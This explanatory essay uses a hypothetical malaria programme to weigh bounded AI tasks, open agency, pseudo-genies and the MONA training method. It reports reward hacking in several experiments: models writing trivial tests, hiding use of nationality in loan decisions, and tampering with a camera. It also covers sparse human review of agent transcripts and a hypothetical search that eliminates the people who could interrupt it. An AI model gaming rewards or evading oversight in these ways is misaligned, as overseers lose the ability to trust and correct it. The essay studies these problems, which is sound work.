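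METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. But METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to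 model training on its own.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others speed up. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

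Anthropic's formal monitoring shows people only a small sample of what its agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its main internal platform. Mint reports that one automatic system reviews their work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Researchers also see the work of the agents they direct, but a person who reads only those 50 transcripts depends on another AI to decide which ones matter.

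Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study in which Anthropic found that agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring. This waiting creates pressure to hand over decisions, though more slowly than the split-second contests Drexler had in mind. Most of the input agents wait for is surely not about strategy, and a company could let them settle many small questions while people keep the large ones. But on the island, the order of the whole programme may depend on whether last year's survey is good enough, which also looks like a small question.

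## Can the regress end in a planner that is not bounded?

The ministry might want to give all the questions to one AI, because even a question as small as whether last year's survey is good enough can reorder a ten-year programme. That AI would know about the mosquitoes, the budget, the trial and the ferry timetable, and it could follow any effect for as long as it lasted. Nobody would have to divide its work, so the planning regress would end there. The ministry could still use bounded tasks for everything else.

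### Two good choices of insecticide

The case for an unbounded planner is that tasks interfere with one another. One of the ministry's AIs compares prices and test results for bed nets, and picks nets treated with the cheapest insecticide that still works. Another AI picks the same insecticide to spray on the walls of houses, for the same reasons. Each has done its job properly, but a mosquito that can survive the insecticide on the nets can also survive it on the walls, so the two programmes together breed resistant mosquitoes faster than either would alone.

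Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the island starts with one resistant mosquito for every 1,000 susceptible ones. Either programme alone triples this ratio each year, and both together multiply it by nine. After three years with one programme, the ratio is 27 to 1,000, so fewer than 3 per cent of the mosquitoes are resistant. With both, it is 729 to 1,000, so 42 per cent are resistant. One programme alone would take six years to reach that level. A different insecticide on the walls might have avoided much of this, but it cost slightly more and the spraying AI had no reason to pay for it.

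Checking the tasks in pairs could catch this conflict, but it would miss anything that depends on three or more tasks, as would the 42 yes-or-no questions about their order. The nurses might have time for any two of spraying, drug rounds and ferry screening, but not for all three. Seven tasks form 120 groups of two or more, and twenty tasks form more than a million, so a planner needs a rough idea of which combinations cause trouble.

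*How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, presents Drexler's 2019 report as an argument against "task lumpiness". On this view, powerful AI is safer if people break it into many narrow services, often from separate firms. Delivering bed nets is easy to divide this way, but planning the programme may be one of the lumpier jobs, meaning those that are harder to split up.

### Soares's dilemma

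In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that dividing a system doesn't remove the danger. He debates an "Imaginary Eric", based on Eric Drexler, and warns that he is probably misunderstanding the real Drexler in important ways. Imaginary Eric says that good engineers split the work among services instead of letting one system do everything. Each service helps people with a fragment of a hard problem, and none has goals of its own for the future.

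Soares replies that if the split leaves out whatever makes intelligence powerful, the services will be too weak to matter. If it doesn't, he argues, one of them will contain enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI to aim at what people want. He worries most that an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly extend to many new subjects while its good behaviour does not. He compares this to people inventing birth control even though natural selection had shaped them to have children. On the island, the AI to worry about would be the one clever enough to notice the clash between the nets and the spray.

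The dilemma is weaker for malaria than for the task Soares was discussing, which was whether people with narrow AI services could carry out a "pivotal act", something big enough to end the period of acute danger from AI. People have planned successful malaria programmes without any AI, so a planner about as good as an experienced epidemiologist could be very useful to the island without being able to do anything a person can't. Soares doesn't show that every planner is either too weak or too dangerous. But the ministry would presumably keep replacing its planner with better ones, and it isn't clear how it would know when to stop.

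### A planner with a budget and no stake

Drexler had published much of an answer three years earlier. Section 38 of his report argues that broadly capable systems, human or artificial, work by coordinating narrower ones. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers, and it would gain little by merging their daily work. Someone has to coordinate them, but that person shares only a little of their knowledge.

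Drexler also gives an example from machine learning, a 2017 translation system that used a managerial component to send each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. Nobody assigned the experts their subjects, but during training they specialised in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning. He concludes that putting a complex job inside one opaque system only hides the division of labour.

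This is a good reason to expect that a capable planner will have parts, but it gives less reason to think the coordinating part is safe. The translation system's manager handles a few words at a time and never has to plan a programme. The island's coordinator doesn't need to know how to treat a net with insecticide, but it must know that the nets and the walls will carry the same insecticide and realise that this matters.

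Drexler argues in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) that dividing labour among the parts of a system does not make them less competent, and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles. He accepts the very capable planner that worries Soares, but not the claim that such a planner is inherently dangerous. Writing a plan can be a bounded task, with limits on time and budget. The planner also needs no stake in the outcome. It receives a goal as a prompt, returns some plans and stops. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) calls such plans "information artifacts, not commitments".

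Drexler bases his argument that a planner can lack a stake on what training selects for. Evolution kept the animals that survived long enough to breed, so all their abilities developed around survival. Developers keep the models that do tasks well, and a model's own survival is not part of the score. A standard argument is that almost any final goal gives an AI a reason to seek resources and protect itself. Drexler points out that this applies only to systems that actually pursue a final goal, and a system can reason about a goal without pursuing it. He allows that models may copy the desire for power and survival from the people whose text they learn from, and that some kinds of training, and commercial pressure, could also produce systems with lasting aims. He says his approach reduces risk but does not eliminate it.

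Soares doubts that skill at long tasks can be so easily separated from wanting an outcome. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he notes that AI at the time wasn't great at long jobs such as novel engineering projects, and also didn't behave much as if it wanted anything. He thinks these two facts are connected, and calls the point almost tautological. He uses "wanting" to describe behaviour, roughly that a system keeps steering towards a result whatever gets in the way.

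A ten-year malaria plan has to survive floods, strikes and resistant mosquitoes, so something must keep responding to setbacks. That need not be the planner, because the ministry could give each piece of bad news to a fresh copy and ask for a new plan. The ministry and the planners together then want malaria gone, in Soares's sense, and the ministry can end this by not asking for more plans. This is an advantage of Drexler's design, but it depends on the planner having no aims of its own to write into the plan, and the ministry can't establish that by limiting how long the planner runs.

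### An hour's work and thirty years of consequences

Every real planner has limited time and computing power. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), writing about the design of artificial agents, describe humans and robots alike as "resource bounded", because neither can do arbitrarily large computations in a fixed time. The idealised agent of decision theory, by contrast, has no such limits. If limited time and computing power were enough to make a planner bounded, nobody could build an unbounded one, and the word would not help the ministry distinguish one planner from another.

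A one-hour limit doesn't even fix how much selection the planner does. If it can assess 1,000 plans a second, it can assess 3.6 million in an hour, and choosing the best takes nearly 22 bits of selection. A system a thousand times as fast would manage nearly 32 bits in the same hour. A cap on computation would limit selection more reliably than a cap on time, though better programs would do more with the same computation.

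The hour also puts no limit on what the plan contains. A planner can write "release sterile mosquitoes every spring for thirty years" in about a second. The ministry could add other limits, but each has its own gap:

| Type of limit | Instruction to the planner | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Stop after an hour | The plan commits the island for thirty years |
| Subject | Think only about malaria | Maternity wards lose their nurses to the spraying teams |
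| Time span | Ignore everything after year ten | The best drug stops working in year eleven |
| Consequences | Affect nothing outside the malaria programme | Almost no useful plan qualifies |

Limits on subject and time span restrict what the planner thinks about, but the plan can still affect everything else. These limits can even make the plan worse. A planner that ignores year eleven will see no harm in using a drug so heavily that the parasite becomes resistant to it just after the programme ends.

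The ministry needs a limit on consequences, perhaps with a list of the side effects it will tolerate. To apply that limit, someone has to forecast the consequences in every subject and year they might reach. So a planner that reliably keeps its plans within bounds may need to be unbounded in what it considers. Drexler would probably not object, since he argues that a system can know a great deal about the world and still do a narrow task. But his description of design work assumes that its ends are bounded in space, time and value. A factory may come close to this. "Eliminate malaria within ten years" is a bounded goal too, but its side effects may continue after the goal is met.

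One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* saw no reason why an undivided agent couldn't also have time and budget limits. If it can, those limits are not what makes a divided system safer.

### Searching for plans, hard or mildly

Even a planner with no goals of its own can return a harmful plan, because a harmful plan may score well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that a powerful search can meet the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, even in software meant to be a mere tool. In one of his examples, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They had left out a component that seemed indispensable. The algorithm's solution turned the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This algorithm plainly had no goals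 of its own. A search for malaria plans that rewarded fewer recorded cases might likewise favour closing the clinics that record the most.

Bostrom also thought the search itself might become dangerous. A sophisticated program could begin by planning its search, including where to look and how to use its computers. If it looks for the method most likely to produce an answer in the time allowed, it might find one that begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating the people who could interrupt it. The search for a plan is then itself planned, this time inside a single machine. A deadline doesn't prevent the danger, and may make extra computers more useful.

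Drexler's partial answer is that in the design systems he describes, developers select each component for how well it does its task, so activity unrelated to the task wastes effort and tends to disappear. But this doesn't rule out a harmful activity that helps with the task. The ministry would do better to run the planner on computers that the planner can't add to, and to give it no way to act except by returning a plan.

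It could also ask for a less determined search, which Arbital calls mild optimization. If people ask a mildly optimizing AGI to paint one car pink, it paints one car instead of filling the universe with pink cars, because it isn't trying that hard to maximise its score. The 95 per cent rule for the cauldron was a step in this direction, though it still allowed a flood.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more careful rule called a quantilizer. It starts with a large stock of ordinary plans, such as those that competent epidemiologists might write. It ranks them by expected results and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original stock, so

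$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{\text{average harm of the ordinary plans}}{q}.$$

If one ordinary plan in 10,000 would be a disaster, and the rule picks from the best hundredth of plans, the chance of a disaster is at most one in 100. A planner that always takes the top plan offers no such guarantee, because it will choose a disastrous plan whenever one scores best.

This rule weakens the search to less than 7 bits of selection in this example, so the ministry would probably miss some excellent plans. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If the ministry asks for a new plan every month for ten years, it makes 120 draws, and a one-in-100 limit on the risk from each draw no longer rules out a disaster over the whole period. Someone also has to supply the ordinary plans. The rule makes a bizarre plan unlikely, but an ordinary plan can still bind the island for decades.

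### How a human end point becomes an AI one

The ministry might never decide to put an AI in charge of the plan and still end up with one there. Christiano's remedy for the burden of constant consultation, which was to predict most of the person's answers, could lead there. In the exchange on Arbital, he began with a genie that behaves safely as long as people are involved. Applied to the island, the change would go like this:

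1. After each task, the genie asks the minister what to do next, and she tells it. This happens 1,000 times in ten years.
2. The ministry adds a model that predicts her answers.
3. The genie now asks her only with a small probability, such as one in 100. The rest of the time, it acts as if she had given the predicted answer.
4. The same goes for her chances to intervene. Where the genie would have paused in case she objected, it usually predicts whether she would have.

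Christiano called the result a pseudo-genie. The minister now gives about ten orders, and the model supplies the other 990.

When the survey finds resistant mosquitoes in the north, the AI has to predict what the minister would order. To get this right, it must weigh the combined effects of the spraying, the drugs and the trial, or reproduce her way of weighing them. The series of planners still ends, formally with the minister, but the AI does nearly all the planning, even though nobody asked it for a ten-year plan. Yudkowsky anticipated this. As he understood Christiano's agents, they would do the long-range forecasting internally, as part of predicting which short-term strategies people would approve.

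Christiano made a weak claim and a strong claim about safety. The weak claim is that the pseudo-genie won't fail catastrophically unless it predicts inaccurately or the original genie fails catastrophically. He thought this was obvious. The strong claim is that, if the person behaves sensibly, a merely inaccurate prediction isn't enough, and it must be one that seems obviously and badly wrong. (He set aside one difficulty, an AI that thinks it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person it is predicting.)

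He allowed that the predictions could be wrong, but thought most errors would lead the AI to do things for a while that weren't quite what people wanted, rather than pursue some alien goal. A model might misjudge which nets the minister prefers, but it doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that she won't give an order that will obviously kill her.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, with some conditions. One was that people must answer as they would have if they had been present throughout. A minister who missed the last 99 decisions may answer differently from one who made them. His larger doubt was about prediction, because he expected that most of the genies people should want to build could not reliably predict human answers at the most critical moments.

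He illustrated this with ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, but anyone looking inside would see that its balls are white. Similarly, the minister may have approved the cheapest insecticide nine years in a row, but that record is little help in predicting her decision in the tenth year, when the cheapest one turns out to kill fish. The model may be most confident in its prediction when it should consult her instead.

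Calling her at random wouldn't catch many of these cases. If five of the 1,000 decisions are critical, ten random calls have only about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them. Her ten real answers are also too few to measure the model's accuracy well. Even if all ten match its predictions, an error rate as high as one in four would be hard to rule out.

Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that add up, as in his example of the remark a person makes only once in a hundred rounds. In a related example, a genie relies on a person to check its work from ten angles. Suppose she has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a particular fault from each angle, independently of the others. A model that always predicts her most likely response will predict that she misses it every time, and so let the fault through. The real person would catch it 97 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thought this exact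 case unlikely, since someone who misses a fault once will tend to miss it again. He was more worried about a gradual decline over perhaps a million predicted rounds, in which no single prediction looks like a bad mistake.

The model could instead predict an objection in three randomly chosen checks out of ten. This would restore the right number of objections, but they would be useful only if the model could tell which plans she would object to.

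The underlying disagreement was about why an AI would need people. Christiano argued that people are needed only where they have abilities that the AI lacks, so a strictly superhuman AI would have no reason to involve them. Yudkowsky thought that people also provide direction. In his view, a machine might answer every well-defined question better than any person and still pursue something people wouldn't want if it had to come up with all its own orders.

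### What bounded tasks are still worth

The surveys, spraying and deliveries can all remain bounded tasks whether the ministry chooses an unbounded planner or drifts into having one, and this still helps. The AI that organises spraying in the north has a list of houses, a budget and an end date, and no authority to hire anyone. Drexler describes such limits as bounds on authority and resources, not capability. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares the arrangement to ordinary institutions, where operational units get defined jobs and people revise the plan when they see the results. If the planner is wrong about the mosquitoes, the ministry may lose a season's spraying but can still change course. With a pseudo-genie, though, the model usually also decides whether to change course.

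If the planner is unbounded, giving the AI bounded tasks no longer keeps long-range optimisation out of the system. Yudkowsky wanted to limit an AI so that the dangerous search would never run. Here the search does run, and it produces the tasks, however small each one is. The planner might have the ministry move nurses to the spraying teams, close a little-used laboratory, and leave a post empty when the last person who can forecast drug supplies retires. Each task is finite and might seem reasonable, but after eight years of them the ministry might be unable to run the programme without the planner.

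The ministry's power to stop any task is also less useful than it seems, because there may be no point at which it can safely abandon the whole plan. People who are often infected with malaria build up partial immunity, which fades when they are rarely exposed. If the ministry loses faith in the plan in year six and ends the nets and drugs, malaria could return to a population with less immunity than it had at the start. The ministry could insist on a plan that it can abandon after any task without leaving the island worse off. But to check whether a draft meets that condition, someone would have to forecast the same ten years as the planner.

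## Can separating the proposing of plans from the judging of them end the regress?

If checking the plan means forecasting the same ten years as the planner, the ministry could at least give that job to a different system. One AI would write plans, others would look for faults in them, and none could commit the island to anything. This is the idea behind the open agency model, which Drexler proposed in 2023 as an alternative to a single AI that plans and acts for itself.

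### Who does what in an open agency

On the island, the work would go like this:

1. Several generative models, which produce output in response to a prompt as chatbots do, receive the goal and the budget. They write many different ten-year programmes, most of which the ministry will throw away.
2. Other models act as critics. They compare the drafts, look for faults and forecast the results.
3. The minister chooses a plan, with the critics' reports in front of her.
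4. Further AIs, each with its own task, schedule and budget, carry out the plan a little at a time.
5. Separate monitors report what happened, and the ministry revises the plan.

Proposing and judging are roles rather than separate systems, so the same model could write a plan in one call and criticize it in the next. Drexler thinks this arrangement suits jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time. He considers a single agent fine for playing a board game or driving a car, where decisions come quickly.

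This does deal with the regress as the ministry first met it. Nobody has to cut the plan-writing into pieces, because each proposer writes a whole plan. The series stops at once, at several planners that have no authority. Someone must still design the arrangement of roles, but one design can serve for many programmes, like the ministry's standard form. (Drexler would let AI models help with the design, and he regards planning the work as part of the work.)

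One commenter on Drexler's post doubted that choosing among proposals adds much. A proposal for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes of information. Even someone who read four billion proposals and picked one would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, about what people want. The rest of the plan's content comes from the proposer. The commenter thought people could contribute far more by comparing a series of pairs, with the proposer building on each answer. Another commenter warned that a system of well-behaved parts can still drift towards something nobody wants, as companies full of decent people sometimes do.

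### Where a machine can keep the score

Separating proposers from judges works well when a machine can do the judging. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. The language models propose changes, the evaluator scores each result, and the models build their next attempts from the best programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve can't modify one of the functions that its users supply, apparently the evaluator. In its best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

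*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a similar search to a problem that shows why this works. One version of the problem is to put as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones so that no two rows and two columns have ones at all four crossings. A ten-by-ten grid has 45 pairs of rows and 45 pairs of columns, so a computer can check a proposed grid with 2,025 quick tests, but there are about 10^30 possible grids. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes problems of this type as often easy to evaluate but hard to solve.

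Even an exact score can mislead people about progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes searches that get stuck in loops, where the score may rise slowly by chance without any real improvement.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, and his colleagues applied the same division of labour to plans in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics tests it against a formal description of the problem. The errors they find go into the next prompt, and the loop continues until a plan passes or the attempts run out. Any plan that passes is correct as long as the formal description is correct.

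Without critics, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans would have worked. With a critic and up to 15 rounds of correction, GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of a set of block-stacking problems and 70 per cent of a set of delivery problems. But when the researchers renamed the objects and actions in the block problems, it solved only about 10 per cent. The critic was as exact as before, but GPT-4 rarely produced a good plan for it to approve. Newer models need less help. Later in 2024 the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, without a separate critic, solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary block problems and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones.

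### What could score a ten-year plan?

The ministry could build some critics of this kind. A short program can check that the survey comes before the spraying, that the spending fits the budget, and that no nurse has to be in two districts on the same day. It can't check whether the plan will get rid of malaria, because nobody can write rules for how mosquitoes, drugs and villagers behave that are as exact as the rules for stacking blocks.

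A simulation of the island is probably the nearest substitute. A search like AlphaEvolve's could run thousands of draft plans through it overnight. But a thorough search tends to find the plans that rely most heavily on the simulation's mistakes. Records from islands that have eliminated malaria would help correct these mistakes, but only to the extent that those islands resemble this one.

That leaves judgment by epidemiologists or by AI critics that have learned from their writing. In Drexler's model, the ministry also revises the plan as results come in, but the minister has to choose a draft before there are any.

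### The same critics with worse drafts

Suppose the ministry's critics are good. They pass 90 per cent of sound plans and only 5 per cent of unsound ones. How far the minister can trust a plan that passes still depends on what the proposers write:

| Sound drafts in every 1,000 | Sound drafts that pass | Unsound drafts that pass | Unsound share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
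| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

The critics are equally good in all three rows. A pass multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by 18, but this raises odds of 1 to 99 to only 2 to 11. A second set of critics would reduce the unsound share in the last row to 23 per cent if its mistakes were independent of the first set's.

The figures change again if developers train the proposer to pass. Take the middle row, and suppose that ten of the 900 unsound drafts have a fault the critics never notice, such as an optimistic guess about how many villagers will take the drugs. All ten pass. About 35 of the other 890 pass too, which gives the same total of 45. In each round of training, the proposer learns to write each kind of draft in proportion to how many of that kind passed in the round before:

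| Rounds of training | Unsound share of the drafts | Share of drafts that the critics pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 14% |
| 2 | 12% | 90% |
| 22 | 50% | 95% |
| 44 | 91% | 99% |

At first the training helps a lot, because it removes the drafts that the critics recognise as bad. After that, the drafts with the hidden fault have a small advantage, because they always pass while the critics reject one sound draft in ten. Over many rounds, the faulty drafts' share grows. If the critics never rejected a sound draft, that share would level off at one in eleven. A minister who watched only the pass rate would think the proposer was steadily improving.

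### Is checking easier than producing?

These examples assume critics that are right at least nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could check the plans that matter most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, he argues that an AI useful enough to save the world would have to know things about the world that people don't, so people couldn't work out all the results of its plan before carrying it out. He adds that they couldn't be sure of doing so even if the plan came from a human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them.

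Christiano replied the same month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that the claim was overconfident because in almost every kind of research and development people find it much easier to check a result than to produce one. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar point in a podcast interview with Filan (2025). He said he often sees research proposals that he recognises as great ideas but would not have come up with himself.

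John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, objected later that year in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He suggested that people who share Christiano's intuition are often thinking of puzzles such as equations, which belong to a class of problems whose answers are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. It is easy to write one, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

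Wentworth's example refutes the general rule, but the ministry doesn't need critics that can judge every plan. It can reject any plan they can't follow, and Drexler calls poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection. It could also ask for plans that are easy to check, such as one that tries each measure in two districts before relying on it. The ministry would then lose any excellent plan that nobody could explain to it.

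Christiano's evidence may also cover less than it seems to, because engineers usually check a design partly by building it. The experts who compared pairs of research ideas had no results to look at, and they did no better than chance. Yudkowsky's doubt therefore seems well founded for plans that the ministry can't test first, even though the island is very different from the cases he had in mind.

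### Foresight from the overseer

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present a training method meant to produce an AI that learns a long-term strategy only if its overseer, the person or system that rates its actions, can see the point of it. They accept the loss of plans that nobody can explain. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning that the training is short-sighted but the overseer's ratings take the long term into account.

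MONA is a response to reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two actions that work together and would not succeed separately. For example, an early action might make a later rating less reliable. MONA does not address reward hacking that takes only one action, such as a chatbot flattering its user.

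In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI at step i learns to choose the action that leads to the highest total reward from then until the last step, T:

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} + \dots + r_T.$$

(Many versions give later rewards less weight.) Under MONA, it learns to choose the action with the highest value of

$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps, and the actual later rewards don't count.

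Suppose an AI proposes one task a month, and the ministry measures success by the fall in recorded cases. Spraying in March would prevent 50 cases immediately, and the overseer expects it to prevent another 100 later. A mosquito survey would prevent none immediately, but the overseer expects it to prevent 400 later by improving the spraying. The totals are 150 and 400, so the training favours the survey.

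Suppose the AI proposes a new clinic form on which nurses record fewer mild cases. The form changes nothing in March but makes the figures look better for years afterwards. Ordinary training would reward the AI for all those later gains, even if nobody noticed where they came from. Under MONA, the AI is rewarded only for what the overseer thinks the form is worth, which is probably nothing. She doesn't have to detect the trick, as long as she sees no particular reason to reward it.

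Farquhar and colleagues use a simplified causal model to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the rating of its current step, for example by making a poor proposal sound better than it is.

### Code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. They gave both methods the same feedback, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

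In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. The researchers trained on 649 problems, evaluated on 500, and ran each method ten times. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced lower measured reward but better programs.

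The second setting used loan applications. The model had to summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

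$$0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4.$$

Over five runs, the MONA model scored about that much. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, although a monitor looking for references to nationality found almost none. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, which showed that it had been using nationality, while the MONA model's score stayed about the same.

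The third setting was a small game on a four-by-four grid. The AI was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole in view of a camera, but it could collect a second reward by interfering with the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data released by Google DeepMind. With ordinary training, the AI cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. In another test, the researchers started with an AI that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating.

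This result is so clean partly because the overseer was close to perfect. The researchers computed its estimates from a strategy that already solved the game as intended. When they added random errors to the estimates, the AI had to optimise over more steps to do well. Even with large errors, they could find a number of steps at which it usually succeeded without cheating, but the cheating returned when it optimised over even more steps.

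Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect overseer with simple statistical models that learned from examples what good behaviour looked like. In the best run the AI never cheated, but it did as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This was a small pilot. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most versions only once. Heath points out that an AI that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The pilot suggests that a weak overseer makes MONA much less useful, but it hardly tests whether a learned overseer would stop a competent AI from cheating.

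Filan also questioned the programming experiment. An easy test is still a correct test, so short-sighted training gives the model no reason to write harder ones unless the rater prefers them. Lindner, who worked on MONA, thought the rater probably did slightly prefer thorough tests, and that this was probably the main reason the model kept writing them. The team had not tried a rater that looked only at correctness. Lindner defended the setup as a fair imitation of a human overseer, who would also find it odd to see the same trivial test ten times.

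### How the overseer looks ahead

The overseer has to estimate what a step will be worth later, and there are many ways to do this. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The examples from the island are new:

| How the overseer makes the estimate | What this could mean on the island |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the step would help if the overseer did the rest | The minister asks whether she could use the survey herself |
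| Judges the step's usefulness, on the assumption that the AI will continue | She asks whether the survey will help whoever plans the spraying |
| Relies on a more powerful predictor | She consults a prediction market or a research team |
| Finishes the job in a simulator or in reality | Her staff plan the remaining years in a simulation |
| Lets the AI finish the job in a simulator | The AI plans those years in the simulation |
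| Lets the AI finish the job in reality and uses the result | The ministry waits ten years |

The last method is ordinary training again. The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than writing one and carrying it out. They therefore side with Christiano in that argument, at least for steps small enough to judge.

In the loan experiment, they also tried basing the estimate on outcomes. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result became the summary's rating. The summaries soon began to convey nationality again. The overseer has to base the estimate on whether the step looks sensible, not on how it turns out.

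Ratings based only on an imagined future can still reward manipulation. Filan described an objection by Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Suppose an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and a reader rates each paragraph by imagining the finished book. If the reader imagines enjoying a book that is really propaganda, the ratings will lead the AI towards propaganda. Lindner agreed that an AI could get high ratings this way, but thought that short-sighted training was unlikely to lead the AI to this strategy unless it was already planning it.

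Filan thought the most dangerous overseer would have an intermediate amount of foresight, enough to predict that the new clinic form would lead to good figures but not enough to understand why. An overseer with less foresight wouldn't reward the form, and neither would one who understood the reason for the improvement. Lindner accepted that a prediction market could fail like this, since some traders might foresee the improvement and bet on it without telling anyone why. He doubted that a person thinking a step through would often make the same mistake.

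### What short-sighted training gives up

An AI that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss brilliant strategies that the overseer can't. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who later recognized it as superb. An AI trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

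Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this might be too pessimistic. The commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it, and Lee thought about it for a long time. Some opening moves that programs have discovered look bad until a player works through the next ten moves or so, but that is a small part of a game that usually lasts about 200. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgment of a good amateur and measuring how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected that, with good enough feedback, such a program would get well beyond human level but miss some exceptional moves.

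Farquhar and colleagues give some mathematical support for this. They prove that if the overseer correctly estimates how much reward she would get by taking over after each step, a perfectly trained MONA agent will earn at least as much as she would by doing the whole job herself. It may earn more, because it can find a better step than she would have found and still rely on her estimate of what follows. They also prove that the agent will be as good as possible if the estimates come from the best possible strategy, but an overseer who had that strategy would have little need for the agent.

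The theorems concern measured reward, which may not be what people want. In the programming experiment, training with MONA earned less measured reward but produced better programs. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which were still weak enough for developers to catch and correct most failures. They developed it for AI whose strategies people can't reliably check.

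### Where the planner is in a MONA system

Nobody in a MONA system has to write the ten-year plan. The AI proposes a task each month, the overseer estimates what it will be worth later, and after 120 months the tasks form a programme. But the overseer can only make those estimates by considering what the tasks will do together. She gives the survey a score of 400 only because she knows it will improve the spraying.

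By the test of adaptation, then, much of the planning belongs to the overseer. If she learns during training that mosquitoes in the north have become resistant, her ratings change, and so do the tasks that the AI learns to propose. If the AI could work out that a survey would help but the overseer could not, training would give the AI no reason to suggest one. The AI searches for good next steps and may find some that the overseer would never have thought of.

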